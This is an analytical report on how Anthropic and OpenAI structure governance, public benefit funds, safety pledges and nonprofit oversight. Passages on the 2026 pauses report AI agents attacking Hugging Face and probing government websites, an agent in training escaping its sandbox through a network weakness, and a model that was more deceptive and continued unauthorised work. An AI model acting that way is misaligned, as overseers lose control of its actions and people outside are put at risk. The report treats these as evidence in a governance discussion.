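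| Share price | Multiple of the baseline | Fund's share if the steps compound | Fund's share if each step is half the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| $249 | 3 | 9% | 13% |
| $415 | 5 | 11% | 21% |
| $830 | 10 | 15% | 41% |

If each step is 50% above the last, a tenfold rise in the price passes five steps, because the fifth is at about 7.6 times the starting price and the sixth is at about 11.4 times. If each step instead adds half the starting price, the same rise passes 18.

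Anthropic's wording fits either reading. The phrase "above a set baseline" suggests that every step starts from the same point, which favours equal steps. But with equal steps, the fund's share would exceed 100 percent once the price had risen 25-fold. So Anthropic presumably intended the steps to compound, meant to set a ceiling, or expected its board to stop adding shares at some point. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* pointed out that, as of October, Anthropic had not said whether there would be a ceiling. The reported threshold of $124.50 does not show which reading is right, because the first step is the same on both.

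All of these percentages depend on the board agreeing every time. At $124.50 a share, Anthropic would be worth about $2.2 trillion, and the directors would be deciding whether to commit about $45 billion without any obligation to do so. If they declined, it is hard to see who could sue, because Delaware law gives the directors of a public benefit corporation so much freedom.

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's structure will come when the public benefit is costly, Boston 25 News reported. Adding shares to the fund may not be that test, because a company that Anthropic owns would still hold them. Stockholders would lose more when the fund gives shares away, or sells them and gives away the money. The board could therefore take every step in the growth rule and still be slow to spend.

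### Promises by founders and employees

Anthropic's seven founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company's prospectus lists holdings for the seven that total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. Eighty percent of that is 1.36 billion shares, worth about $113 billion at the offer price.

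Employees can pledge shares to charities of their choice. Anthropic matches these pledges, giving three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. About half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before September 30.

Anthropic says that these promises and the fund together commit roughly 20 percent of its shares to public purposes. The published figures come fairly close to that:

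| Promise | Shares, in millions | Portion of Anthropic before the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 5.0% |
| Founders' pledge | 1,361 | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's matching shares | 550 | 3.2% |
| Employees' own pledges | about 240 | 1.4% |
| Total | about 3,000 | about 18% |

The figure for employees' own pledges is the least certain, because it comes from TechCrunch's estimate that they are worth $23 billion. Pledges made since September may partly explain why the figure differs from 20 percent.

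The founders' pledge is the largest of the four and probably the least binding. The founders have not named a charity or announced a date, so no charity could sue if they did not give. A founder's circumstances or opinions could also change considerably over the decades it might take to spend such a fortune.

The matching scheme is the firmest commitment. UA.News reported that Anthropic treats the matching shares as obligations in its prospectus, although the final amount depends on whether employees honour their own pledges. The employees also choose the recipients, so Anthropic no longer controls the money once it transfers the shares.

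Charities will have to wait for most of the money. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard. Some will then put their shares into donor-advised funds, which hold donations until the donor recommends a charity, which can take years. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. If some of those groups also assess AI companies, they will be relying on donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price.

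### How the three designs compare

Faisal reported that Anthropic describes its fund as roughly analogous to the OpenAI Foundation. Both hold shares in an AI developer and exist to spend money for the public good. But the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, whereas Anthropic's business owns the fund.

| | Windfall clause | Anthropic's fund | OpenAI Foundation's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
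| What triggers payment | Annual profit above 0.1% of world output | A decision by the fund to give; extra shares need a 50% rise in value and the board's agreement | A decision by the Foundation to give |
| Who controls the money | An outside distributor | Anthropic, as the fund's owner | The Foundation's board |
| Who can cancel it | The company and the distributor, acting together | Probably Anthropic alone | Not OpenAI's business: the shares are charitable assets under state supervision |
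| Who benefits | Humanity broadly, especially people whom AI harms | Undefined, but possibly nonprofits and "specific populations" | All of humanity, under the Foundation's charitable purpose |

The windfall clause is the only one of the three that would force anyone to pay. The Foundation has to use its assets for its mission, but it largely decides how quickly. Anthropic has even more freedom, since it can choose the pace, the recipients and whether to add shares.

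The designs also differ in how much they give away when a company is moderately successful. Under the Oxford schedule, a company whose profits equal 1 percent of world output gives away only 0.9 percent of them. The proportion rises to about 10 percent when profits reach 2 percent of world output, and to 18 percent when they reach 10 percent. Leaving taxes aside, if a stake entitles its owner to the same percentage of profits, a 5 percent stake is worth more than the clause until profits pass about 1.3 percent of world output, or about $1.5 trillion a year. The Foundation's stake of about 22 percent is worth more until profits pass 11 percent of world output. The clause is therefore best understood as insurance against one company capturing a large part of the world economy. In less extreme cases, a stake gives the public more, provided that somebody spends it.

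That proviso matters most at Anthropic. A company that owns its own benefit fund can delay giving when it is short of money, favour causes that help its business, or avoid recipients who criticise it. Anthropic may do none of these things, and its founders and staff have pledged far more of their own wealth than is usual in business. But the announcement gave the people Anthropic says it wants to help no new legal claim to the fund's $75 billion. Anthropic could give them one without pledging more shares, by transferring the fund's shares to an independent charity or by signing a contract with an outside distributor, as O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. It would then lose some of the flexibility it wanted, because it could no longer change its plans alone.

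## How founding documents rank safety against profit

Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation can put off giving money away for years. A company may have to act on a promise to put safety before profit much sooner, whenever it has a model ready to sell and doubts about how the model will behave. Neither company's statement of purpose specifies what should happen then, so the answer depends on the directors' duties and on policies the companies write for themselves.

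### Safety and money in the mission statements

In the "Long-term safety" section of its Charter, OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to encouraging other developers to adopt it. Apart from the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI names nothing in the section that it would give up for safety, and it does not mention profit.

It was more direct about money in its tax filings. OpenAI's nonprofit must describe its mission every year to the Internal Revenue Service, which can use the description to judge whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected the descriptions for 2016 to 2024:

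| Filing for | Safety | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | OpenAI wants to help the world build "safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself develop and responsibly deploy safe AI | Same |
| 2022–2023 | As in 2021, and OpenAI will build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Same |
| 2024 | No mention | No mention |

The word "safely" appeared in only two of OpenAI's filings, although every filing before the last one referred to safe AI in some form. For 2024, OpenAI cut its mission description to one sentence: its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

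Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, was the first to notice the change in OpenAI's mission statement, and he took it as a sign that the company now ranks profit above the safety of its products. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it rephrased the mission but kept the same goal, which it had planned to reach mainly by trying to build safe AGI.

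The dates partly support OpenAI. The mission sentence in its 2024 filing had been in the Charter since 2018, so OpenAI adopted an old mission rather than inventing a laxer one. But it also deleted the phrase about financial return, the only words in the filings that ranked the mission against money. That phrase had become hard to reconcile with OpenAI's funding, since in late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless the company restructured.

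Ebrahim's more practical objection is that the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group will be hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission does not mention it. He acknowledged in his article, carried by Claims Journal (2026), that California had obtained several conditions meant to promote safety. The most important of them, explained in the next part of this section, still requires directors to look to the mission.

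Anthropic's stated public benefit has never included the word "safe", though both the 2021 version and the later one commit it to developing AI "responsibly". Almost any useful product could serve the 2021 aim, the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later aim, humanity's "long term benefit", gives directors better grounds for accepting a loss now to avoid a disaster later. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic calls its aim the "Company Purpose", which the Los Angeles Times describes as developing advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity". Under any of these wordings, the directors must balance the purpose against other interests.

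### What directors may weigh

OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", according to the California Attorney General's memorandum. The rule relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate alter how a board exercises its powers.

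Under the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit company, the mission came first in every decision, as *Not For Private Gain* pointed out while the terms of the reorganisation were still open. The mission now comes first only on safety and security, and directors balance it against stockholders' interests on everything else. Anthropic's directors balance mission and stockholders' interests in every decision, including those on safety and security.

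A hypothetical decision shows the difference. A developer has finished a model that sometimes goes beyond its instructions. A three-month delay to fix the problem would cost the company $5 billion in sales, including $2 billion in profit, but would cut the chance of a serious incident from 3 percent to 1 percent. An incident would do $60 billion of harm to the public and cost the company another $20 billion, so on average the delay would save the public $1.2 billion and the company $0.4 billion. Users would lose $0.5 billion in value beyond what they would have paid for the model.

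Overall, the delay costs stockholders $1.6 billion and leaves everyone else $0.7 billion better off.

Anthropic's board would have to consider both figures. If it counts a dollar for the public as worth *w* dollars for stockholders, it should delay the model when 0.7*w* is greater than 1.6, which means when *w* is above about 2.3. Delaware law sets no value for *w*. A court would probably uphold a decision either to delay or to release, provided the directors had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

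If the delay is a safety matter, OpenAI Group's board would have to disregard the $1.6 billion in lost profit. The mission then favours waiting, and would do so even if the loss were $20 billion. If the delay is an ordinary business matter, the board is in the same position as Anthropic's.

| Consideration | OpenAI Group, safety matter | OpenAI Group, business matter | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
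| Harm to the public from an incident | Must weigh | Must weigh | Must weigh |
| Benefits that users lose by waiting | May weigh, as part of the mission | Must weigh | Must weigh |
| Stockholders' lost profit | May not weigh | Must weigh | Must weigh |
| Money the company needs to pursue its mission | Unclear | May weigh | May weigh |

A duty to consider only the mission does not require directors to choose the safest option. If delaying a model's release would prevent $1.2 billion in harm but deprive users of $1.5 billion in benefits, perhaps because the model is good at medical research, the public would be $0.3 billion worse off and the mission would favour release. Directors who are convinced that their products do great good can therefore justify taking risks without mentioning stockholders.

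The last row of the table shows a bigger gap. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out, and staying there takes a great deal of money. A director could therefore argue that losing $5 billion in sales would damage the mission. The rule clearly excludes stockholders' interest in that money, but it is less clear whether it excludes this argument. If it doesn't, directors could still weigh most of the lost sales by counting them as harm to the mission.

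Much also depends on what counts as a safety matter, which OpenAI has not defined publicly. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general described the category as including every decision that members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) make in that role. So the rule should apply to anything the committee takes up, but it is less certain to apply to decisions that nobody brings to the committee, such as how much computing power to use for testing or whether to launch before a rival does. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could plausibly count as a safety matter or not. The wording in Delaware News (2025) is slightly broader than California's because it covers issues related to OpenAI's technology as well as to the enterprise, but it does not settle such cases either.

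In the invented example, a company could decide whether to delay the model on commercial grounds alone, because a model that ignores its instructions is a defective product. Most people would still call the delay a safety matter.

The rule requires directors to ignore lost sales, but managers make most decisions about models. Under OpenAI's safety policy, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Directors may see only the options that managers present to them.

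Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of its safety incidents over the past year. The warning seems fair, but the incidents are weak evidence of a breach. They show that OpenAI took poor precautions, and a board can fail at safety without considering stockholders at all.

### Pledges to pause in the safety policies

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's certificate of incorporation sets the level of danger at which the company would stop training or selling a model. Those details are in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which each company can rewrite. Both first appeared in 2023 and have changed a good deal since.

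*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025) reduced the levels of dangerous capability to two. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well.

OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. These are real limits, but the check on overall risk becomes easier to pass as rivals become more reckless, because a model adds less risk when similar ones are already in use.

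The framework also calls for OpenAI to stop further development once it judges that a model has reached the Critical level, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards such a model would need, and said it would update the framework before any model reached that level.

That plan failed in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On August 18, it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and announced on September 3 that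 GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had still not updated the framework by then.

OpenAI could say that it kept to the purpose of the pledge, because it held back risky work until it had better protections. But it designed those protections after it had the dangerous model, when a long halt would have been most expensive. Writing them in advance was meant to avoid making that decision under commercial pressure.

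OpenAI published a second policy in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level and applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers those it uses internally. On outside testing, OpenAI wrote only that it "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI's most demanding promises have the least legal support, because the penalties it can face under California law are for breaking the weaker Frontier Governance Framework.

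Anthropic made the clearer pledge to pause and then withdrew it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, reports that in the first version of its policy the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in spring 2025. Then, on February 24, 2026, it replaced the structure of the policy and dropped the pledge. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and adds an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. It relies mainly on a roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports, which are due every three to six months and in some cases go to outside reviewers. Anthropic lists three more versions issued by May 26.

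According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the argument for dropping the pledge was that a pause by one company achieves little while the others carry on. In its 2026 announcement of the new version, Anthropic presented the revision as a way to strengthen what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The risk reports do give outsiders more to examine. In them, Anthropic is supposed to describe the full danger its models pose, even when rivals' models are just as dangerous.

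Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that people had relied on the old promises in making important decisions, and that many outsiders now think Anthropic broke its word. In a second post on the policy, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He gave it some credit for requiring senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to be involved before large advances in capability.

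The criticism is mostly right. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so their existence did not excuse it from the pledge. They had become stronger by 2026, and a pause would have set Anthropic back further, but a pledge to pause is only useful if the company still keeps it when pausing would be a serious setback.

The two companies reached similar positions in different ways. Anthropic openly removed its commitment to stop. OpenAI kept such a commitment in one policy but left it out of another, then developed and released a model at the level where it was supposed to apply. Both companies also take rivals' conduct into account when they set their own standards.

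### Restraint that cost money

Since the companies can rewrite their policies, what they do when safety is expensive is better evidence of how they rank it. The most convincing case would be one where a company gave up a lot of money before anything had gone wrong and without anyone forcing it to. The main examples from the second half of 2026 meet that standard to different degrees:

| Action | What prompted it | Cost |
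|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and its largest run for longer, July–August | The attack on Hugging Face by its agents, and early test results for Astra | "Significant" costs and delays to research |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | An agent that got out of its test environment, among other incidents | Competitive cost, by OpenAI's account |
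| OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal safety tests | Sales from a launch planned for October |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | Concern that safety work was not keeping up | Six weeks of sales from the model, or more |

No government appears to have ordered any of the four. Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In any case, an order would show how officials rank safety but reveal little about the company.

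OpenAI's two pauses in training were expensive, but both followed incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, it rebuilt its research systems, and it now monitors much more of what its models do. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety work. These lasting costs are better evidence of its priorities than a short pause.

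The September pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in training exploited a weakness in OpenAI's network and reached a public chatbot, although it was meant to have no internet access. Monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that such an alarm was false. After the incident, it halted training, evaluations and some other uses of its most powerful models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, so it had strong reasons to be seen to act.

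OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of voluntary restraint, because the model had not caused a public incident and was not the one that escaped on September 20. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes continued with work nobody had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. In this case, OpenAI had made the model more persistent at difficult tasks, and it was also more inclined to overstep.

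Even so, customers would not have wanted an assistant that misreported its own work, and OpenAI had other products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Cancelling the release probably cost OpenAI money, but less than it would have cost a company with only one new model.

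By November OpenAI had made some of this routine. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its public release. The new requirements slow releases, as OpenAI acknowledged, and the company could relax them as easily as it introduced them.

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay its next model. Amodei said the company would hold the model back for six weeks, and for longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). No single incident prompted the decision, although Anthropic was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The delay applies to general release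 (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), so it would not by itself stop Anthropic from training more models or using them internally.

A rough calculation suggests that a six-week delay would cost Anthropic much less than the $5 billion in the invented example above. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, so six weeks of sales come to nearly $8 billion. If the new model would have raised sales by 10 percent, the delay would cost about $0.8 billion. A $5 billion loss would require a model that raised sales by almost two-thirds.

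Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, so investors did not seem to mind it. They may have thought a careful launch would protect the company's reputation, or that a model worth delaying must be very capable. The rise makes it hard to treat the delay as a large sacrifice, though Anthropic could not have known in advance how the market would react.

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are much weaker evidence. They fill 93 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and include the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that a draft reviewed by Reuters had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business, compared with about 38 pages on risks in SpaceX's prospectus. But Anthropic gave up nothing by including these warnings,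 and investors still bought the shares. Companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and a clear warning protects them if investors later sue.

Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends on new models, and that "continuous and overlapping" releases are part of staying at the frontier. It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic also warned investors that it might have to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense", as The New Republic noted in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. The nearest public figure, which Wang and Soni cite, is for one week in July, when safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing.

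Anthropic also told investors it believes that the market will reward safe and reliable AI. Where that is true, safety is also profitable, and the company does not have to rank one above the other. The delays of 2026 mostly seem to have been of this kind, or at least cheap enough that a board could approve them under either company's rules. OpenAI's mission-only duty would matter if a delay cost far more than the company gained in reputation. Anthropic's directors would then be free to release the model, while OpenAI's would need a reason other than stockholders' financial interests.

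## How OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to enforce its mission

A rule that directors must ignore stockholders' interests on safety matters has little effect unless somebody can overrule or replace directors who break it. At OpenAI, this is the job of the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation is a mission guardian, a body that investors did not choose and that can override them for the sake of the company's mission. The nonprofit's best-known attempt to use its power, in November 2023, failed within five days, even though it had more power then than it has now.

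### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled all of OpenAI, including the for-profit arm that sold ChatGPT. No investor could vote the directors out or veto their decisions. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of them later said they had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission.

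People with no vote on the board then forced it to back down. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, employees threatened to resign en masse, and Microsoft assured them all of jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing it would paralyse the company's work. Outside investors were withdrawing from plans to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company at zero. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Adam D'Angelo stayed and is still a director.

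Had the board stood by its decision, it would have controlled a company with few staff and an uncertain supply of computing power.

The directors were partly responsible for the failure. They gave the public few details, and Dario Amodei turned them down when they approached him about replacing Altman. A board with a specific complaint and a replacement ready might have kept more of the staff on its side. The episode is therefore good evidence that a nonprofit board needs enough employee support to carry out a decision, but weaker evidence that it can never dismiss a popular chief executive.

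### Amoral drift

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter uses the episode to revise Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of "amoral drift", their name for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time.

In their account, the pressure comes from takeovers. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but harmful practice, and a bidder who plans to adopt it offers stockholders a higher price for their shares. Suppose also, for illustration, that a stockholder would gain $1,000 by selling and would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm. If her few shares have only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the bid, refusing to sell is worth half a cent to her, so she sells. Directors who foresee this adopt the practice themselves to keep the share price high and deter bidders. Many directors also believe the law obliges them to maximise profit, so the drift can happen without a bidder.

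Hart and Zingales suggested taking power away from stockholders, for instance through shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI already had such a board in 2023. The chapter concludes that OpenAI had guarded against stockholders when it needed to guard against "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers it could not do without. OpenAI had given them large claims on its future profits. Superstakeholders have more power than ordinary stockholders because they can bring the company to a halt over a decision they dislike, rather than just selling their shares.

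OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. A sale of their shares that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. They also had less to fear from a risky strategy than most workers do, because other AI companies would have hired them quickly.

The chapter describes its account of the employees' motives as speculation. They may have trusted Altman, or thought the directors were wrecking the mission. They had reasons of both loyalty and money to want him back, so their behaviour does not show which mattered more.

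One remedy in the chapter is to pay staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and share awards usually run for about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Another remedy is to borrow from investors who care about the mission, using debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon that mission, though few investors may want such debt.

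In 2025 OpenAI replaced capped profits with ordinary stock, which gave employees even more to gain from growth. Microsoft's hold has weakened, because OpenAI can now use any cloud provider. But OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Hart and Zingales's original concern about scattered stockholders would then apply as well. The Foundation's present powers protect it more against stockholders than against a walkout by employees.

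### Control over directors and the company's structure

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N stock. While the Foundation holds this stock, its board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them.

Stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's reading of the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI Group has nine directors, so stockholders could remove up to three a year. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its roughly 22 percent against removal, about 85 percent of the remaining shares would have to favour it. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

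Stockholders can therefore remove a director but cannot appoint one. *Not For Private Gain* still raises the concern that they could target directors who put the mission first. The risk seems small now but would grow if the Foundation's stake shrank. With a 10 percent stake, the Foundation could not block a removal if 74 percent of the other shares voted for it.

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

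- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its certificate that states the mission;
- merge, or sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock that can vote for directors, with some exceptions for its Class B stock;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

These approvals make a hostile takeover very difficult, because a bidder who bought every ordinary share on the market still could not appoint a director. They do much less to control how OpenAI Group behaves, since the company does not need approval under this list to train a model, sign a military contract or lobby against a law.

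The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. An incomplete notice does not count. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal and charge the Foundation for them. The board may also give up the Foundation's Class N stock. The memorandum does not list this as an event that requires notice, although it would presumably count as a change of control.

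Notice gives the state time to object but no power to veto. The memorandum also provides for meetings twice a year with members of a Foundation committee and every quarter with senior executives of OpenAI Group. The discussions at these meetings are not public.

OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and OpenAI Group cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The Foundation could use this provision to borrow a team of engineers to check the company's safety work, though there is no public sign that it has done so.

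### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's most direct power over AI models belongs to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, originally to advise the board, with Altman as a member. In September of that year it became an oversight body with the authority to delay releases (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman was no longer a member, and Zico Kolter, who led the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman.

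Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the Foundation. It oversees OpenAI's safety and security processes for developing and deploying models, and has an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions in that area. It can require precautions, including halting a release, even if a model meets the company's own standards, such as the tests in its Preparedness Framework.

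The approval right is hard to assess because its terms are in an unpublished contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The memorandum says only that the right should match the committee's practice before the reorganisation, which outsiders do not know either. The right might require managers to ask before they act, or it might only let the committee object to things it hears about. In the second case, the committee would depend on somebody telling it about a problem in time.

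The committee's power over models that OpenAI uses only internally is also uncertain. The committee oversees development, but the strongest measure listed in the memorandum is halting a release. To stop a training run, the committee would probably have to rely on its approval right.

Kolter can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees as an observer. He receives the information the board regularly gets, plus anything else it receives about safety and security. This keeps the directors from leaving him out, but he could still miss what managers don't tell the board. To find out more, he would have to ask, and the duty to support the Foundation should then entitle him to an answer.

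### Two boards with nearly the same members

The main weakness of this system is that most of the Foundation's directors supervise themselves. Nine of its 11 directors also make up the board of OpenAI Group. Only Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, serve only on the Foundation's board. If the Foundation can remove OpenAI Group directors by a simple majority, these two would need four more votes, all from members of OpenAI Group's board.

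The nine people who sit on both boards also have different duties on each. Suppose OpenAI Group lobbied against a law that would protect the public but reduce its profits. The nine could properly take the lost profits into account as Group directors, but as Foundation directors they serve only the mission, and would then have to consider whether the people who approved the lobbying should keep their seats.

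California's answer to this problem is annual training in the two sets of duties. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provides it together with outside lawyers, so the company helps train the directors who oversee it. Not For Private Gain argued that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to OpenAI Group, the Foundation's power to hire and fire means almost nothing. That power would then mainly protect those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft.

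There is a reasonable case for sharing some directors. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests that the board of 2023 was too remote from employees and Microsoft to predict how they would react, and directors who know the business are less likely to make that mistake. The chapter also cites research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe. Some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps protect the mission, but such companies also do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. Two or three shared directors could probably provide the necessary knowledge, so this argument does not justify nine.

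Directors who sit on both boards should not face conflicting duties on safety and security, because on those issues they must consider only the mission. But directors can still have personal reasons to want OpenAI to grow. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, out of ten on the Foundation's board at the time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, lead the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which also buy OpenAI's services.

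Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides which relationships could compromise a director's judgement. Altman is the only director who is also a manager. The advocacy website *OpenAI Report Card* alleges a pattern of self-dealing. Its examples include a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which the site says Altman, D'Angelo and Greg Brockman own shares.

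Owning shares in one of OpenAI's suppliers is a more worrying tie than being a customer. A customer has some interest in getting better models quickly, but also wants them to be safe. A shareholder in a supplier gains whenever OpenAI spends more on expansion, and so has a clearer reason to dislike a pause.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

California and Delaware gave OpenAI a year from the reorganisation to have two directors, Kolter and one other, who served only the Foundation. Christiano was appointed on September 9, seven weeks before the deadline. California's text calls for a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but the Delaware Department of Justice described the requirement without that word. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano meets the requirement.

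He is well qualified for the role. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He still advises the government, and the OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself in that job from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

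Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated the risk at roughly 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, but stressed that these figures were subjective. He did not want his appointment to count as an endorsement, and asked people to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

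*OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum and suggested that OpenAI made it for publicity during an uproar over safety. In its announcement, the Foundation responded to this kind of doubt by saying that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The timing suggests that OpenAI was under pressure. But it could have met Delaware's requirement by taking an existing director off OpenAI Group's board, and it instead chose a well-known critic of the industry's safeguards.

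Christiano's formal power is modest. He has one of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board and none on OpenAI Group's, where he is an observer. He also sits on the Safety and Security Committee. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still members, directors who serve on both boards have three of the committee's five votes.

### How the committee has used its powers

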